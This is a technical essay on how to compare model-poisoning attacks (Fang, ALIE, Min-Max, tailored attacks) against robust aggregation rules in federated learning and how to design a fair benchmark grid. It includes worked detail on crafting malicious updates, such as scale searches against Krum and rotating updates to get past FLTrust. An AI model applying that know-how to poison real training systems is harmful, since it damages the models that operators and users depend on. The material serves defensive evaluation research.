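Mouri and colleagues give figures in the Fang row for the mean, median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, and dashes for the other six rules. They describe the attack as tailored to Krum and trimmed mean, so the dashes are reasonable. But by the same reasoning, the figures for the mean and Multi-Krum come from transferred versions, so the row uses a transferred attack for some rules that lack their own version and leaves others blank.

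Leaving a cell empty is accurate, but it can change what a comparison seems to show. The Fang attack has a native version for only two rules in the table, the median and trimmed mean, and under both it did more damage than the stronger version of XFED on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by 34.6 points with the median and 52.4 with trimmed mean, compared with 26.1 and 51.2 for XFED. XFED had some of its largest effects on CIFAR-10 under Clipped-Clustering (63.2 points) and FLAME, a defence against backdoors (67.5 points), where the Fang attack has no figure. The results show that XFED works against more defences, but not that it would beat a Fang attack written for those defences.

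Readers can also mistake a dash in a results table for a zero. The dash may mean that the attack has no version for the rule, that nobody ran the attack, or that the run failed. The table should show which, because only the first reason is about the attack itself.

### Transferring a version from another rule

Fang and colleagues use transferred versions for an attacker who doesn't know the server's rule and has to assume one. A transferred version therefore measures the damage from an attacker who guessed wrong. They tested this with logistic regression on MNIST, with an attacker who saw only the malicious clients' data. The figures are error rates:

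| Attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Krum version | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed-mean version | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The Krum version has an attack impact of 56 points on Krum but only 3 on trimmed mean and 5 on the median. Fang and colleagues count relative increases in error, so they say that it transfers well. They report some of the same measurements again in their tests of defences, with error rates that differ from the first ones by 1 or 2 points, so an impact of 3 points is not far above the noise.

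The trimmed-mean version of the attack had no effect on Krum. This version moves coordinates slightly outside the range of honest values, and over thousands of coordinates these small shifts add up to a large distance. Krum rejects updates that are far from the others.

A low error rate under a transferred attack does not show that a rule is robust. Fang and colleagues proposed a defence in which the server keeps a small validation dataset, measures how each client's model changes the loss on it, and removes the most harmful models before applying its usual rule. When they combined this defence with trimmed mean, the trimmed-mean version of their attack left the error rate at 0.12, the same as without an attack, while the Krum version raised it to 0.18. Neither version was designed to account for the defence, and testing only the trimmed-mean version would have made the defence look more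 effective than testing only the Krum version.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then designed an attack for this type of defence in which all malicious clients send enormous updates. The server tests the effect of removing one client at a time, using a robust rule that already filters out extreme updates. Removing any single client therefore changes very little, so all clients get nearly the same score and some of the enormous updates get through. On MNIST, the new attack lowered accuracy under this defence by 84.2 points, compared with 0.3 for the Fang attack.

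However, the two papers may not have tested the same defence. Fang and colleagues apply a robust rule to the models that remain, which would still limit extreme values. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's argument works only if the remaining updates are combined without such protection. The 84.2 points may therefore overstate the weakness of the original defence.

### Substituting a rule-agnostic attack

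The experimenter could also run Min-Max or Min-Sum against FLTrust. An attacker who knows the rule can run these attacks too, and so could do at least as much damage. The result helps in judging FLTrust but not the Fang attack, so it belongs in a separate row, labeled with the name of the attack that produced it.

The choice of substitute attack can greatly change the result. Under Krum on MNIST, with an attacker who saw the honest updates, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measured an attack impact of 0.1 points for Min-Max and 28.5 for Min-Sum. Running both and entering the higher figure gives that cell two attempts when other cells get one.

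Agnostic attacks are also a good check on cells that look properly filled. Xie and colleagues gave figures for the Fang attack and for Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attack under all eight of their defences. They assumed that both attackers knew the rule and saw the updates of all genuine clients. These are the error rates under FLTrust on Purchase, the dataset of shopping records:

| Attack | Error rate (%) | Attack impact (points) |
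|---|---|---|
| None | 21.45 | |
| Fang | 56.05 | 34.6 |
| Tailored | 20.24 | −1.2 |
| Min-Max | 65.16 | 43.7 |
| Min-Sum | 57.69 | 36.2 |

An attacker who knew the server ran FLTrust could have used Min-Max and gained 43.7 points. The tailored attack did no damage, so whatever version Xie and colleagues ran was a poor fit for this rule.

The same happened with FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from one round to the next. On MNIST, the error rate under the Fang and tailored attacks was 4.72%, the same as with no attack, while Min-Max raised it to 95.21%. A rule-aware attack that does far less damage than Min-Max should therefore be presumed badly adapted unless there is evidence otherwise.

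### Re-deriving the attack

To re-derive an attack, the experimenter solves its objective again with the new rule in the formula. This is hard to do exactly because a crafted update can have millions of coordinates. Rules such as Krum are also generally not differentiable, so the attacker can't follow a gradient to the best update. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reduce the problem to a single number by fixing the direction p in u* = ū + γp and searching only for the scale γ. In each round, the attacker tries a value of γ, runs a private copy of the server's rule on the honest updates and m copies of u*, and adjusts γ based on the result.

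For Krum, the attacker increases γ if the rule selects the crafted update u* and decreases it otherwise. Each change is half the size of the previous one, and the search stops when γ is within a small tolerance of the last value at which Krum selected u*. Finding γ to within a thousandth of its starting value takes about ten runs of the rule per round.

In the paper's printed algorithm, the first step is a quarter of γ's starting value, so all the steps together add up to at most half of it. The search therefore can't reach any γ below half the starting value. Making the first step half the starting value solves this.

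Trimmed mean doesn't accept or reject whole updates, so the attacker measures how far the result moves from the honest mean and looks for the γ that makes this distance largest. Each step of the search loop depends on a yes-or-no test, so an implementer has to supply one, for example whether the distance has grown since the last successful γ.

#### An example with one coordinate

Suppose eight honest clients send 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.0. Two malicious clients both send v to pull the result down, so the direction is −1 and γ is 1 − v.

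The mean of all ten values is 0.8 + 0.2v, which has no lower limit. Trimmed mean with β = 2 falls until v reaches 0.6. Below that, it discards both crafted values along with 1.2 and 1.4, and the average of the other six is 0.9. The median stops falling earlier, at 0.95, once v is 0.9 or less.

With ten clients, two of them malicious, Krum scores each value on its six nearest neighbours. If v lies between 0.9 and 1.0, Krum selects v. Below 0.9 it selects an honest value, though not always the same one:

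| v | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.983 | 0.975 | 0.95 (crafted) |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.933 | 0.95 | 0.9 (honest) |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 (honest) |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 or 1.1 (honest, tied) |
| −4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 or 1.1 (honest, tied) |

The accept-or-reject search would end at v = 0.9 and move Krum's result by 0.1. The attackers can move it twice as far by sending 0.6. Krum rejects 0.6, but the two crafted values are close neighbours of the honest client at 0.8 and lower its score to 0.21. The next best honest clients score 0.25, so Krum selects 0.8. An attacker would find this by using the distance objective for Krum as well and trying a range of scales.

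It is an open question whether such cases matter in a model with millions of parameters, but they show that the accept-or-reject test simplifies the original aim of moving the result as far as possible.

### Equal tuning effort

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared the Fang attack with their own re-optimised attack on MNIST. In both cases the attacker knew the rule and saw the honest updates. The attack impacts in points were:

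| Rule | Fang attack | Re-optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 20.5 | 33.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.2 | 11.0 |
| Median | 1.7 | 4.4 |

The 1.2 comes from the paper's text, while its table of results gives 1.8 for the same experiment.

The Krum figures are good evidence that tuning matters. On MNIST, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own attack had the same starting point and direction as their Fang baseline, because moving against the signs of the honest mean worked best there. The two attacks differ in how they choose the scale γ. The Fang search halves a large initial value until Krum selects the crafted update. The other search goes on to look for a larger γ that still works. If a single threshold separates the values that work from those that don't, the Fang search ends between half that threshold and the threshold itself, so increasing γ by at most a factor of two raised the attack impact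 by 13.4 points.

The same explanation doesn't work for trimmed mean. In the one-coordinate example, every v of 0.6 or less gives the same result. With many coordinates, the size of the crafted values also stops mattering once they all lie outside the honest range. The Fang attack puts them there by design, and a large γ in the same direction also does. Going by their descriptions, the two attacks should therefore produce almost the same aggregate in any given round. The gap in attack impact, 11.0 points against 1.2 or 1.8, seems most likely to come from a difference in how the experimenters implemented the baseline. The median figures raise the same problem, so it would be wrong to treat either gap as the value of a better search.

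ALIE provides another comparison. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the tailored attacks on every rule in this table moved along the standard deviation of the honest updates, as ALIE does (apart from the sign). The main difference was that ALIE took its scale from a formula, while the tailored attacks searched for it in every round:

| Rule | ALIE | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 20.5 | 36.8 |
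| Bulyan | 33.8 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 22.8 | 45.8 |
| Median | 20.7 | 40.9 |

The tailored attack used knowledge of the aggregation rule and ALIE did not, so the comparison is not fair. It does show how much more damage an attacker can do by adjusting the scale to the rule.

The choice of direction is also a form of tuning. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr let the attacker choose the direction by simulation in their own attacks, but not in the Fang and ALIE baselines. With 20 malicious clients among 100 on MNIST, the attacker uses those clients' data to simulate a small system of 20 honest and 4 malicious clients, tries each direction, and uses the best one in the real attack. Against Krum, when the attacker could not see the honest updates, using the reversed signs of the mean as the direction lowered accuracy by 24.1 points, while using the reversed mean itself raised it by 4.7.

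For a fair comparison, if one attack gets three directions and ten trial runs per round, the experimenter should give the others as many trials, including for the z in ALIE and the ε in inner product manipulation. For attacks designed to work without knowledge of the rule, the experimenter should report two results, one with the published settings and one with settings tuned to the rule. The tuned result belongs in the same knowledge class as the Fang and tailored attacks. If experimenters tune only a paper's new attack, its lead may come from the extra tuning.

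### Where the search can go wrong

#### More than one threshold

The search assumes that Krum accepts the crafted update up to some scale and rejects it beyond that. This can be false. Take the earlier example in which six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5 (mean 0.217) and three malicious clients send the same crafted value. As the crafted value falls from the mean, Krum's response changes several times:

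| Crafted value | Scale γ | Krum selects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.217 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.157 | the crafted value |
| 0.06 to 0.02 | 0.157 to 0.197 | the honest 0.02 |
| 0.02 to 0 | 0.197 to 0.217 | the crafted value |
| 0 to −0.04 | 0.217 to 0.257 | the honest 0 |
| −0.04 to −0.22 | 0.257 to 0.437 | the crafted value |
| below −0.22 | above 0.437 | an honest value |

The result of the search now depends on where it starts. Starting from γ = 1, it tries 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, accepts the last one, and settles at 0.157. Starting from γ = 0.8, it tries 0.8 and then 0.4, accepts 0.4, and settles at 0.437. At γ = 0.157 Krum returns 0.06, which still points the right way, but at γ = 0.437 it returns −0.22, which reverses the training step. An experimenter can guard against this by first testing a coarse grid of scales and then refining the search around the most damaging one.

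#### Damage in one round and damage over training

The search maximises the damage in the current round, but attack impact measures the damage that remains at the end of training. On FEMNIST with trimmed mean, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attack lowered accuracy by 24.3 points, while Min-Max, which doesn't use the aggregation rule, lowered it by 29.7. If both attacks used the same direction, this suggests that moving the aggregate further in each round doesn't always do more harm over training.

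Xie and colleagues suggest that one reason an attack can fail is that its updates cancel out across rounds. They ran the Fang attack against trimmed mean on MNIST and measured the share of coordinates in the crafted update that changed sign from one round to the next. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, the share was about 10% and the model's error rate was high. The share later rose above 40%, so many pushes cancelled the previous ones, and the model recovered. Its final error rate was 5.66%, compared with 2.14% without an attack. Under PoisonedFL, which pushes in the same direction throughout, the final error rate was 88.73%.

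The Fang attack on trimmed mean was already optimal for its one-round objective, so a better search could not have helped. If a re-derived attack does little damage, the cause may be its objective, and the rule may still be weak against an attack that plans over many rounds.

#### Rules with hidden information

The attacker needs a private copy of the rule, but some rules depend on information that only the server has. Adaptive federated averaging, for example, weights each client by its past behaviour. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr set all the weights equal in the attacker's copy, because they didn't assume the attacker knew the real ones. The attack still lowered accuracy by 47.0 points on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, compared with 7.0 points for the Fang attack. They note that it could be stronger with the exact weights.

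For DnC, the hidden information is the random choice of coordinates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested their other attacks against DnC as well as the one tailored to it, which makes it one of the few rules for which we can compare three ways of filling the same cell. The transferred column below gives the most damaging of the attacks tailored to other rules:

| Dataset | Honest updates | Transferred | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Re-derived |
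|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (AlexNet) | seen | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Purchase | seen | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | seen | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| FEMNIST | seen | 48.1 | 13.8 | 79.3 | 78.6 |
| FEMNIST | hidden | 12.7 | 9.3 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

The re-derived attack did the most damage on the three IID datasets, although its lead on MNIST is too small to mean much. On FEMNIST it didn't lead in either case. The transferred attacks had an advantage because only the best of several results counts. Even so, anyone judging a rule should also run agnostic attacks.

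FLTrust is harder because its result depends on an update u₀ that the server computes from its own data. The usual directions may not work either. For example, the reversed mean was the best direction on Purchase for the rules that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared, but no value of γ makes it harmful under FLTrust. When γ is small, the crafted update is a shorter copy of ū, and FLTrust ignores its length and treats it like any honest update that points the same way. When γ is large enough to reverse the update, it points away from u₀ and FLTrust gives it no weight. This would explain why the tailored attack failed under FLTrust in Xie and colleagues' Purchase results, if they used that direction.

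A useful attack on FLTrust has to rotate the crafted update away from u₀. Let φ be the angle between the two. FLTrust gives the crafted update a weight of cos φ, and the update's component perpendicular to u₀ is proportional to sin φ. Their product is greatest at 45 degrees, ignoring the effect on the total weight. The attacker would therefore search over angles, using ū as an estimate of u₀. A table should list this estimate among the attacker's assumptions and put a version that uses the server's real u₀ in a separate row.

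#### A new attack under an old name

After enough changes, a re-derived attack is no longer the original. Xie and colleagues list Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attack as "Opt. Fang", which suggests an improved Fang attack, but it has a different objective. It rewards movement away from the honest mean in any direction, not only against the expected change. A poor result for "Opt. Fang" under FLTrust therefore doesn't show that the Fang attack performs poorly there.

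If an experimenter searches for the best z under each rule and allows negative values, ALIE becomes the tailored attack with the standard deviation as its direction. A table that lists both would contain the same attack twice.

An attack can reasonably keep its name if the experimenter changes the aggregation rule in its objective but leaves the objective otherwise unchanged. A Fang attack on FLTrust would still push against the signs of the expected change, and it could be labeled "Fang, re-derived for FLTrust". If the rest of the objective changes too, the attack needs a new name and its own row. The original Fang cell then stays empty or holds a transferred result, labeled with the rule the attack was written for.

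## How to set up a shared grid of attacks and rules

Careful labels help only if papers test enough of the same cells in the grid, and most don't. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defence papers and found that about 40% relied on simple attacks, such as Gaussian noise and flipped signs or labels. About half used IID data, about 40% used FedSGD, and only 24% tested cross-device training.

The survey's list of attacks shows how little these tests overlap. Nine of the 50 papers used a Fang attack or DYN-OPT, and only one used both, so the survey covers a single direct comparison of the two. Some of the papers are older than these attacks and others defend only against backdoors, which partly explains the low count.

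Khan and colleagues also warn against using MNIST, which they consider so simple that an attack may fail on it whatever the defence. Their abstract states that around 30% of the papers use only MNIST. In their table, 6 of the 50 papers (12%) use only MNIST and 35 (70%) use it alone or with other datasets, so neither figure matches the abstract.

### The FLPoison benchmark

FLPoison, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two ways of computing updates and two levels of difference between clients' data, for a total of 15 × 17 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2,040 settings. Seven of the attacks are backdoor or label-flipping attacks. The other eight are untargeted model-poisoning attacks, which account for 1,088 of the settings.

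All clients take part in every round and compute updates with FedSGD or FedOpt. The server's step size is 1, so FedOpt works like the FedAvg procedure described earlier. The clients train LeNet-5, a small network, on MNIST and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues publish the accuracy under each attack, averaged over all the defences. The table below also averages over the two ways of computing updates and the two levels of difference between clients' data. An attack's impact is the average accuracy without an attack (95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10) minus the average accuracy under that attack. In Mimic, the only new attack here, every malicious client copies the same honest client's update.

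| Attack | MNIST accuracy | MNIST impact | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product manipulation | 56.4 | 38.7 | 65.5 | 5.7 |
| Min-Sum | 57.3 | 37.8 | 65.7 | 5.5 |
| ALIE | 57.6 | 37.5 | 70.1 | 1.1 |
| Sign flipping | 57.9 | 37.2 | 54.2 | 17.0 |
| Min-Max | 60.3 | 34.8 | 65.7 | 5.5 |
| Fang | 60.9 | 34.2 | 50.5 | 20.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 66.5 | 28.6 | 50.3 | 20.9 |
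| Mimic | 93.7 | 1.4 | 65.5 | 5.7 |

Gaussian noise ranks seventh of the eight attacks on MNIST but first on CIFAR-10, while ALIE drops from third to last. The rank correlation between the two orders is about −0.5, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones. Picking the strongest attack on MNIST to use on CIFAR-10 would have been worse than picking one at random.

The order of the attacks on MNIST is uncertain because the first six lie within 4.5 points of one another and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many times they repeated each experiment. Gaussian noise, the Fang attack and sign flipping lead the rest by at least 11 points on CIFAR-10, a gap much less likely to be due to chance.

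Seven of the eight attacks lowered accuracy by more percentage points on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, so these results also don't fit the view that MNIST is inherently robust. Accuracy on MNIST had further to fall, but that explains only part of the gap for most of the attacks. The robustness that Khan and colleagues describe probably depends on the network, the training and the share of malicious clients as well as on the images.

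#### Why ALIE did so badly on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues blame the small z that the published formula gives and conclude that an attacker has to tune z by hand. But the formula uses only the numbers of clients, so z should be the same for both datasets.

The main runs appear to have had 24 malicious clients out of 50 under FedSGD and 4 out of 20 under FedOpt. Zhang and colleagues' version of the formula then gives a z of 1.43 under FedSGD and 0.16 under FedOpt. The FedSGD value isn't small, since Baruch and colleagues did heavy damage on CIFAR-10 with z set to 1. Yet ALIE's average impact under FedSGD was less than 3 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 35 points on MNIST.

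If the code follows the printed formula, a small z could explain the poor result under FedOpt but not the one under FedSGD. The networks and training length also differed between the datasets, and either difference could matter. A few runs on CIFAR-10 with several values of z would show whether tuning helps.

#### Two changes at once

Zhang and colleagues conclude that model-poisoning attacks do more damage under FedSGD than under FedOpt. This agrees with Khan and colleagues, who argue that slower training gives the attacker more time. But if the malicious share was 48% under FedSGD and 20% under FedOpt, the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of having more attackers.

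A malicious share of 48% also causes problems for some of the rules. Bulyan needs at least 4m + 3 clients, which is 99 when m is 24, so the rule tested with 50 clients was not Bulyan as defined. Trimmed mean with β = 24 would average the middle two of the 50 values in each coordinate, as the median does for an even number of clients, so the two rules should have given the same results. But on MNIST under FedSGD, the median averaged 72.1% under attack and trimmed mean 56.2%. The most likely explanation is that trimmed mean ran with a smaller β, which let malicious values through.

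#### Which Fang attack ran

Zhang and colleagues describe only the Krum version of the Fang attack. They also report that it took 97 times as long as normal training, because it runs Krum repeatedly to find an update that Krum will select. The trimmed-mean version has no such search. They therefore seem to have used the Krum version against every defence, which would make one of the 17 cells native and the other 16 transferred.

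The attack placed second on CIFAR-10, which is a good result given that it wasn't written for most of the rules it faced. Zhang and colleagues credit its success partly to the way it evades Krum, but only four of the 17 defences use Krum's scores (Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and Bucketing). The attack may succeed more because it pushes each parameter against its expected change than because it is tailored to particular rules.

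#### What an average hides

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so an attack can lower the average accuracy of 71.2% by about 61 points. An attack would have an average impact of about 20 points if it reduced a third of the defences to guessing and did nothing to the others, or if it took 20 points from every defence. Gaussian noise's average impact of 20.9 points could come from either pattern.

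The first description is probably closer, because Krum, Multi-Krum and the median hold up well against Gaussian noise. According to Zhang and colleagues, the noise works best against defences that look for outliers without using robust statistics. Someone running Krum would therefore learn little from Gaussian noise ranking first in the table. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, so others can recompute individual cells, but they would have to repeat the training.

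The averages for defences have a similar problem. On CIFAR-10, Krum averaged 60.2% accuracy under attack and the plain mean averaged 57.2%. Krum may have been inaccurate even without an attack, as it was in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests, and lost little accuracy to the attacks. Readers can't check this because the published tables give the accuracy without an attack only as an average over all defences.

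### TFLlib, Blades and BackFed

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TFLlib, a framework that varies the training conditions more than the defences. It simulates cross-device training in which slower devices train for a different number of passes and clients that take too long miss the round. The tasks include images, text and tabular data. The aggregation rule is the plain average, weighted by how much data each client has.

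They report that the usual idealised tests often overstate the danger. Under their conditions, the damage varied more between datasets and over time, and several attacks that had seemed consistently strong lost much of their effect. They recommend measuring accuracy throughout training, because the last round alone can be misleading when an attack is unstable.

A shared grid needs both FLPoison's comparison of aggregation rules and TFLlib's more realistic clients. FLPoison can show which rule to choose, but it assumes that every client is always available. TFLlib uses the plain average, so it doesn't show how the attacks would fare against Krum or the median under the same conditions.

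The plain average belongs in any grid. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only three offer a robust rule, either Krum alone or both Krum and Bulyan. The "mean" also needs a definition, since FLPoison weights all clients equally and TFLlib doesn't.

Chen and colleagues also object to attacks that use the honest clients' updates, because a malicious client would have to wait for the slowest honest one before computing its own update, and might then miss the deadline. This is a good reason to keep such attacks in a separate part of the grid, as a worst case.

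Blades, a benchmark suite from Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024), takes a step towards labeled cells. Its documentation lists ALIE and inner product manipulation separately from "adaptive attacks", where it places the tailored attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. The source file of the *Overview* page also lists the Fang attack as adaptive, but that row appears to be commented out. A user who relied on the visible page would therefore test rules against only one adaptive attack. Blades also classifies each attack once, rather than separately for each rule, so its categories can't show that ALIE, for example, has a native version for Krum and none for FLTrust.

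*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, ran popular attacks and defences in a single standardised framework and found that several did worse than their original papers had reported. The gap could come from mistakes in the original code or the new code, less tuning, or different training conditions. A low score in any shared grid is therefore weak evidence against an attack until someone has shown that the same code can reproduce the original result.

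### Fixing the conditions and the rules

A grid should start from one fully specified base condition, covering the dataset and network, how clients compute updates, how many clients exist and take part, how many are malicious, how the data is divided, the number of rounds, the server's step size, what the attackers see and whether they cooperate. Taking any of these settings from each attack's original paper would bring back the differences the grid is meant to remove.

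The share of malicious clients must be within the limit of every rule in the grid. With 50 clients, Bulyan allows at most 11 malicious ones and the theory behind Krum allows at most 23, so 10 satisfies both. If an experimenter also wants to test 20 malicious clients, Bulyan's cells for that setting should stay empty.

The type of training can also rule out defences. Khan and colleagues point out that defences such as FLDetector, which compare a client's updates over several rounds, don't fit cross-device training because the server doesn't pick the same clients each round. The label for such an empty cell should make clear that the defence is the reason.

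The grid also needs to specify each rule's exact version and settings: the number of neighbours in Krum, β in trimmed mean, the threshold in norm clipping, and the number of malicious clients the server assumes. The FLPoison results for trimmed mean and the median show how much these choices can matter. If the server doesn't know the true number of malicious clients, every rule that needs this number should get the same estimate.

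Learning rates are harder to standardise. Zhang and colleagues used lower rates for some defences under which the model learns slowly when clients' data differ. This is reasonable because a rate that suits the mean may be too high for Krum. But the rate also affects how much damage an attack does, and *BackFed* recommends a low server learning rate as protection against poisoning. The experimenter should therefore tune each rule's rate for accuracy without an attack, before running any attacks, and then keep it fixed.

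### The no-attack column and the labels

Every rule needs its own runs without an attack, because attack impacts can't be compared or averaged across rules without them. These runs should use the same starting models and the same division of data as the attacked runs, so that luck in either affects both of the results that are subtracted to measure an attack's impact.

The table below is a small grid of five rules and six attacks. As before, N stands for a native version, A for a rule-agnostic attack and a dash for an empty cell. R marks a re-derived version and T a transferred one.

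| Attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | baseline | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| Sign flipping | A | A | A | A | A |
| ALIE | A | A | N | N | A |
| Inner product manipulation | A | N | A | N | A |
| Min-Max | A | A | A | A | A |
| Fang | T (trimmed mean) | N | N | N | – |
| Tailored (DYN-OPT) | N | N | N | N | R |

Each transferred cell needs a label giving the rule the attack was written for, and each re-derived cell needs a note on what changed and what the attacker has to know. Every later table should include these labels with the numbers.

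Once the attacks in a fixed grid are public, designers of new rules can tune their rules to withstand those attacks. Khan and colleagues recommend testing each defence with an attack written specifically for it, alongside the strongest published ones, and they wrote such an attack for FLDetector. The grid could have an extra row for the most damaging known attack on each rule. That row would contain a different attack in almost every column, so it would help to compare rules but couldn't be part of a ranking of attacks.

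### One code base and equal tuning

All attacks and rules should run in the same code. Otherwise, two programs may use different versions of Krum, or different signs and scales for the updates, and the difference in results will look like a property of the attack.

Shared code can still be wrong, as the doubts about *BackFed*'s low results illustrate. Before filling a row, the experimenter should run the attack under the conditions of its original paper and compare the result with the published one. For ALIE, that could mean CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the clients malicious and z = 1. The row should be filled only if the large published drop reappears, so that a weak result elsewhere in the grid is evidence about the conditions there rather than a sign of faulty code.

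Tuning needs two limits. The first is the number of settings the experimenter may try in full training runs, for instance six values of z for ALIE and six of ε for inner product manipulation. The second is the number of times an attack may run its private copy of the rule within a round, which matters for attacks that search for a scale. Attacks with nothing to tune will leave part of their budget unused, and the experimenter should report this with the published results.

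The experimenter should pick an attack's best setting in one set of runs and measure its damage in new runs. If six settings are equally good, one will still look best by luck, and reporting the run used to pick it would overstate the attack's impact. For sign flipping, ALIE, inner product manipulation and Min-Max, the grid should also include the result with the published settings.

### Repeated runs and published results

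The number of repeats needed depends on how much accuracy varies between runs with the same settings. If the standard deviation is 2 points, two attacks with three runs per cell would have to differ by about 4.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Five runs reduce this to 2.9 points and ten runs to 1.9. Using the same starting models and data for both attacks can reduce it further. Five runs per cell are a sensible minimum for a small grid, with more for cells with close results.

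The published file should have one line per run, containing the attack and its label, the rule and its settings, the conditions, the random seed and the accuracy after every round. Readers can use the per-round accuracies to calculate the best, final or average accuracy, and to see the instability that Chen and colleagues warn about. Failed runs should stay in the file with the reason they failed.

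Reporting each cell's result would also let readers answer questions the experimenters didn't consider. A hospital network that has already chosen the median could look only at that column, and someone who doubts a transferred cell could remove it and recalculate.

### How many runs the small grid needs

The grid above has 30 attack cells, one of them empty. Here is the count for one dataset and one set of conditions, with four candidate learning rates per rule, six settings per attack cell and five repeats of every final result:

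| Stage | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing learning rates without an attack | 5 rules × 4 rates | 20 |
| Tuning the attacks | 29 cells × 6 settings | 174 |
| Measuring accuracy without an attack | 5 rules × 5 repeats | 25 |
| Measuring the tuned attacks | 29 cells × 5 repeats | 145 |
| Measuring four attacks with published settings | 20 cells × 5 repeats | 100 |
| Total | | 464 |

At two hours per run, this would take one graphics processor about 39 days, or eight of them about five days. A university group could manage that, but the number of runs grows quickly as conditions are added. Two datasets, three malicious shares and three levels of data difference make 18 combinations, which require 8,352 runs in total.

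A plan with fewer runs changes one thing at a time from the base condition. It adds one condition for the second dataset, two for other malicious shares and two for other levels of data difference, making six in total. Tuning once per dataset and reusing the results in the other conditions takes 2 × 194 + 6 × 270 = 2,008 runs, close to the number of settings in FLPoison.

This plan can't show whether, say, a higher malicious share matters more when clients' data differ. Reused settings may also put some attacks at a disadvantage, particularly at another malicious share, where the best z or ε may be different. An experimenter with some budget left could start by retuning the leading attacks at that share.

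Runs also differ in length. If the Krum version of the Fang attack takes 97 times as long as normal training, its 11 runs in the first table would take as long as 1,067 ordinary ones, more than the rest of the small grid combined. Zhang and colleagues measured that ratio with a small network on MNIST, so it could be very different for CIFAR-10. Limiting the search to about ten runs of Krum per round, roughly what the tailored attack needs, would save time and give both attacks the same chance to find a good scale.

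## How the share of malicious clients changes the ranking

In most of the tests described so far, about a fifth of the clients were malicious. Khan and colleagues call 20% a common benchmark and use it to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. But testing at only one share favors some rules and attacks over others, and 20% is far more than an attacker could plausibly control in a large network of phones.

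### How many malicious clients each rule allows

The theory behind robust rules covers only a limited number of malicious clients. For n clients, m of them malicious, Zhang and colleagues list the conditions as n ≥ 4m + 3 for Bulyan, n > 2m + 2 for Krum and Multi-Krum, and n > 2m + 1 for the median and trimmed mean. With 50 clients, Bulyan allows at most 11 malicious clients, Krum and Multi-Krum 23, and the median and trimmed mean 24. FLTrust has no such limit, because it relies on the server's own data instead of an honest majority.

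Several rules also use m in their settings, so they change well before they reach their limits. The table below assumes 50 clients, a server that knows m, and malicious clients that all send the same update:

| Malicious clients | Krum: honest neighbours a crafted update needs | Multi-Krum: most updates kept | Trimmed mean: values averaged | Bulyan: most values averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (10%) | 39 | 37 | 40 | 30 |
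| 10 (20%) | 29 | 27 | 30 | 10 |
| 11 (22%) | 27 | 25 | 28 | 6 |
| 15 (30%) | 19 | 17 | 20 | outside limit |
| 20 (40%) | 9 | 7 | 10 | outside limit |
| 23 (46%) | 3 | 1 | 4 | outside limit |

At 46%, Multi-Krum keeps a single update and is the same rule as Krum.

Bulyan still runs with 12 malicious clients and averages two values per coordinate, but its guarantee no longer applies. With 13, the formula for how many values to average in its second stage gives a negative number. Anyone who reports a Bulyan result at 30% must have changed its settings or run it with an attacker count below the true one. A comparison with Krum at that share needs to specify which.

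Staying within the limit doesn't make a rule safe in practice, as the tailored attack's heavy damage to Bulyan at 20% showed.

### How the attacks depend on the share

ALIE's strength depends directly on the share. For the crafted value to be the median with 50 clients, 26 − m honest clients must lie further out, which leaves 24 on the near side. With Φ as the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, this gives

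Φ(z) = 24 / (50 − m)

With 5 malicious clients, the right-hand side is 24/45 = 0.533 and z is 0.08. With 10 it is 0.6 and z is 0.25, and with 20 it is 0.8 and z is 0.84. Quadrupling the number of attackers from 5 to 20 therefore makes each crafted update deviate about ten times as far. Baruch and colleagues' original formula gives larger values (0.20, 0.47 and 1.17), but they also rise steeply.

With only two malicious clients, z is 0, so ALIE sends the honest mean, which does no harm. In a very large network with 1% malicious clients, z is about 0.013.

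#### ALIE, Min-Max and the limit for Krum

A simplified case shows how this affects a ranking. Suppose honest updates differ from their mean only by independent noise spread over many coordinates. Each is then about the same distance r from the mean, and any two are about √2·r apart. A crafted update at distance x·r from the mean is about √(1 + x²)·r from each honest one.

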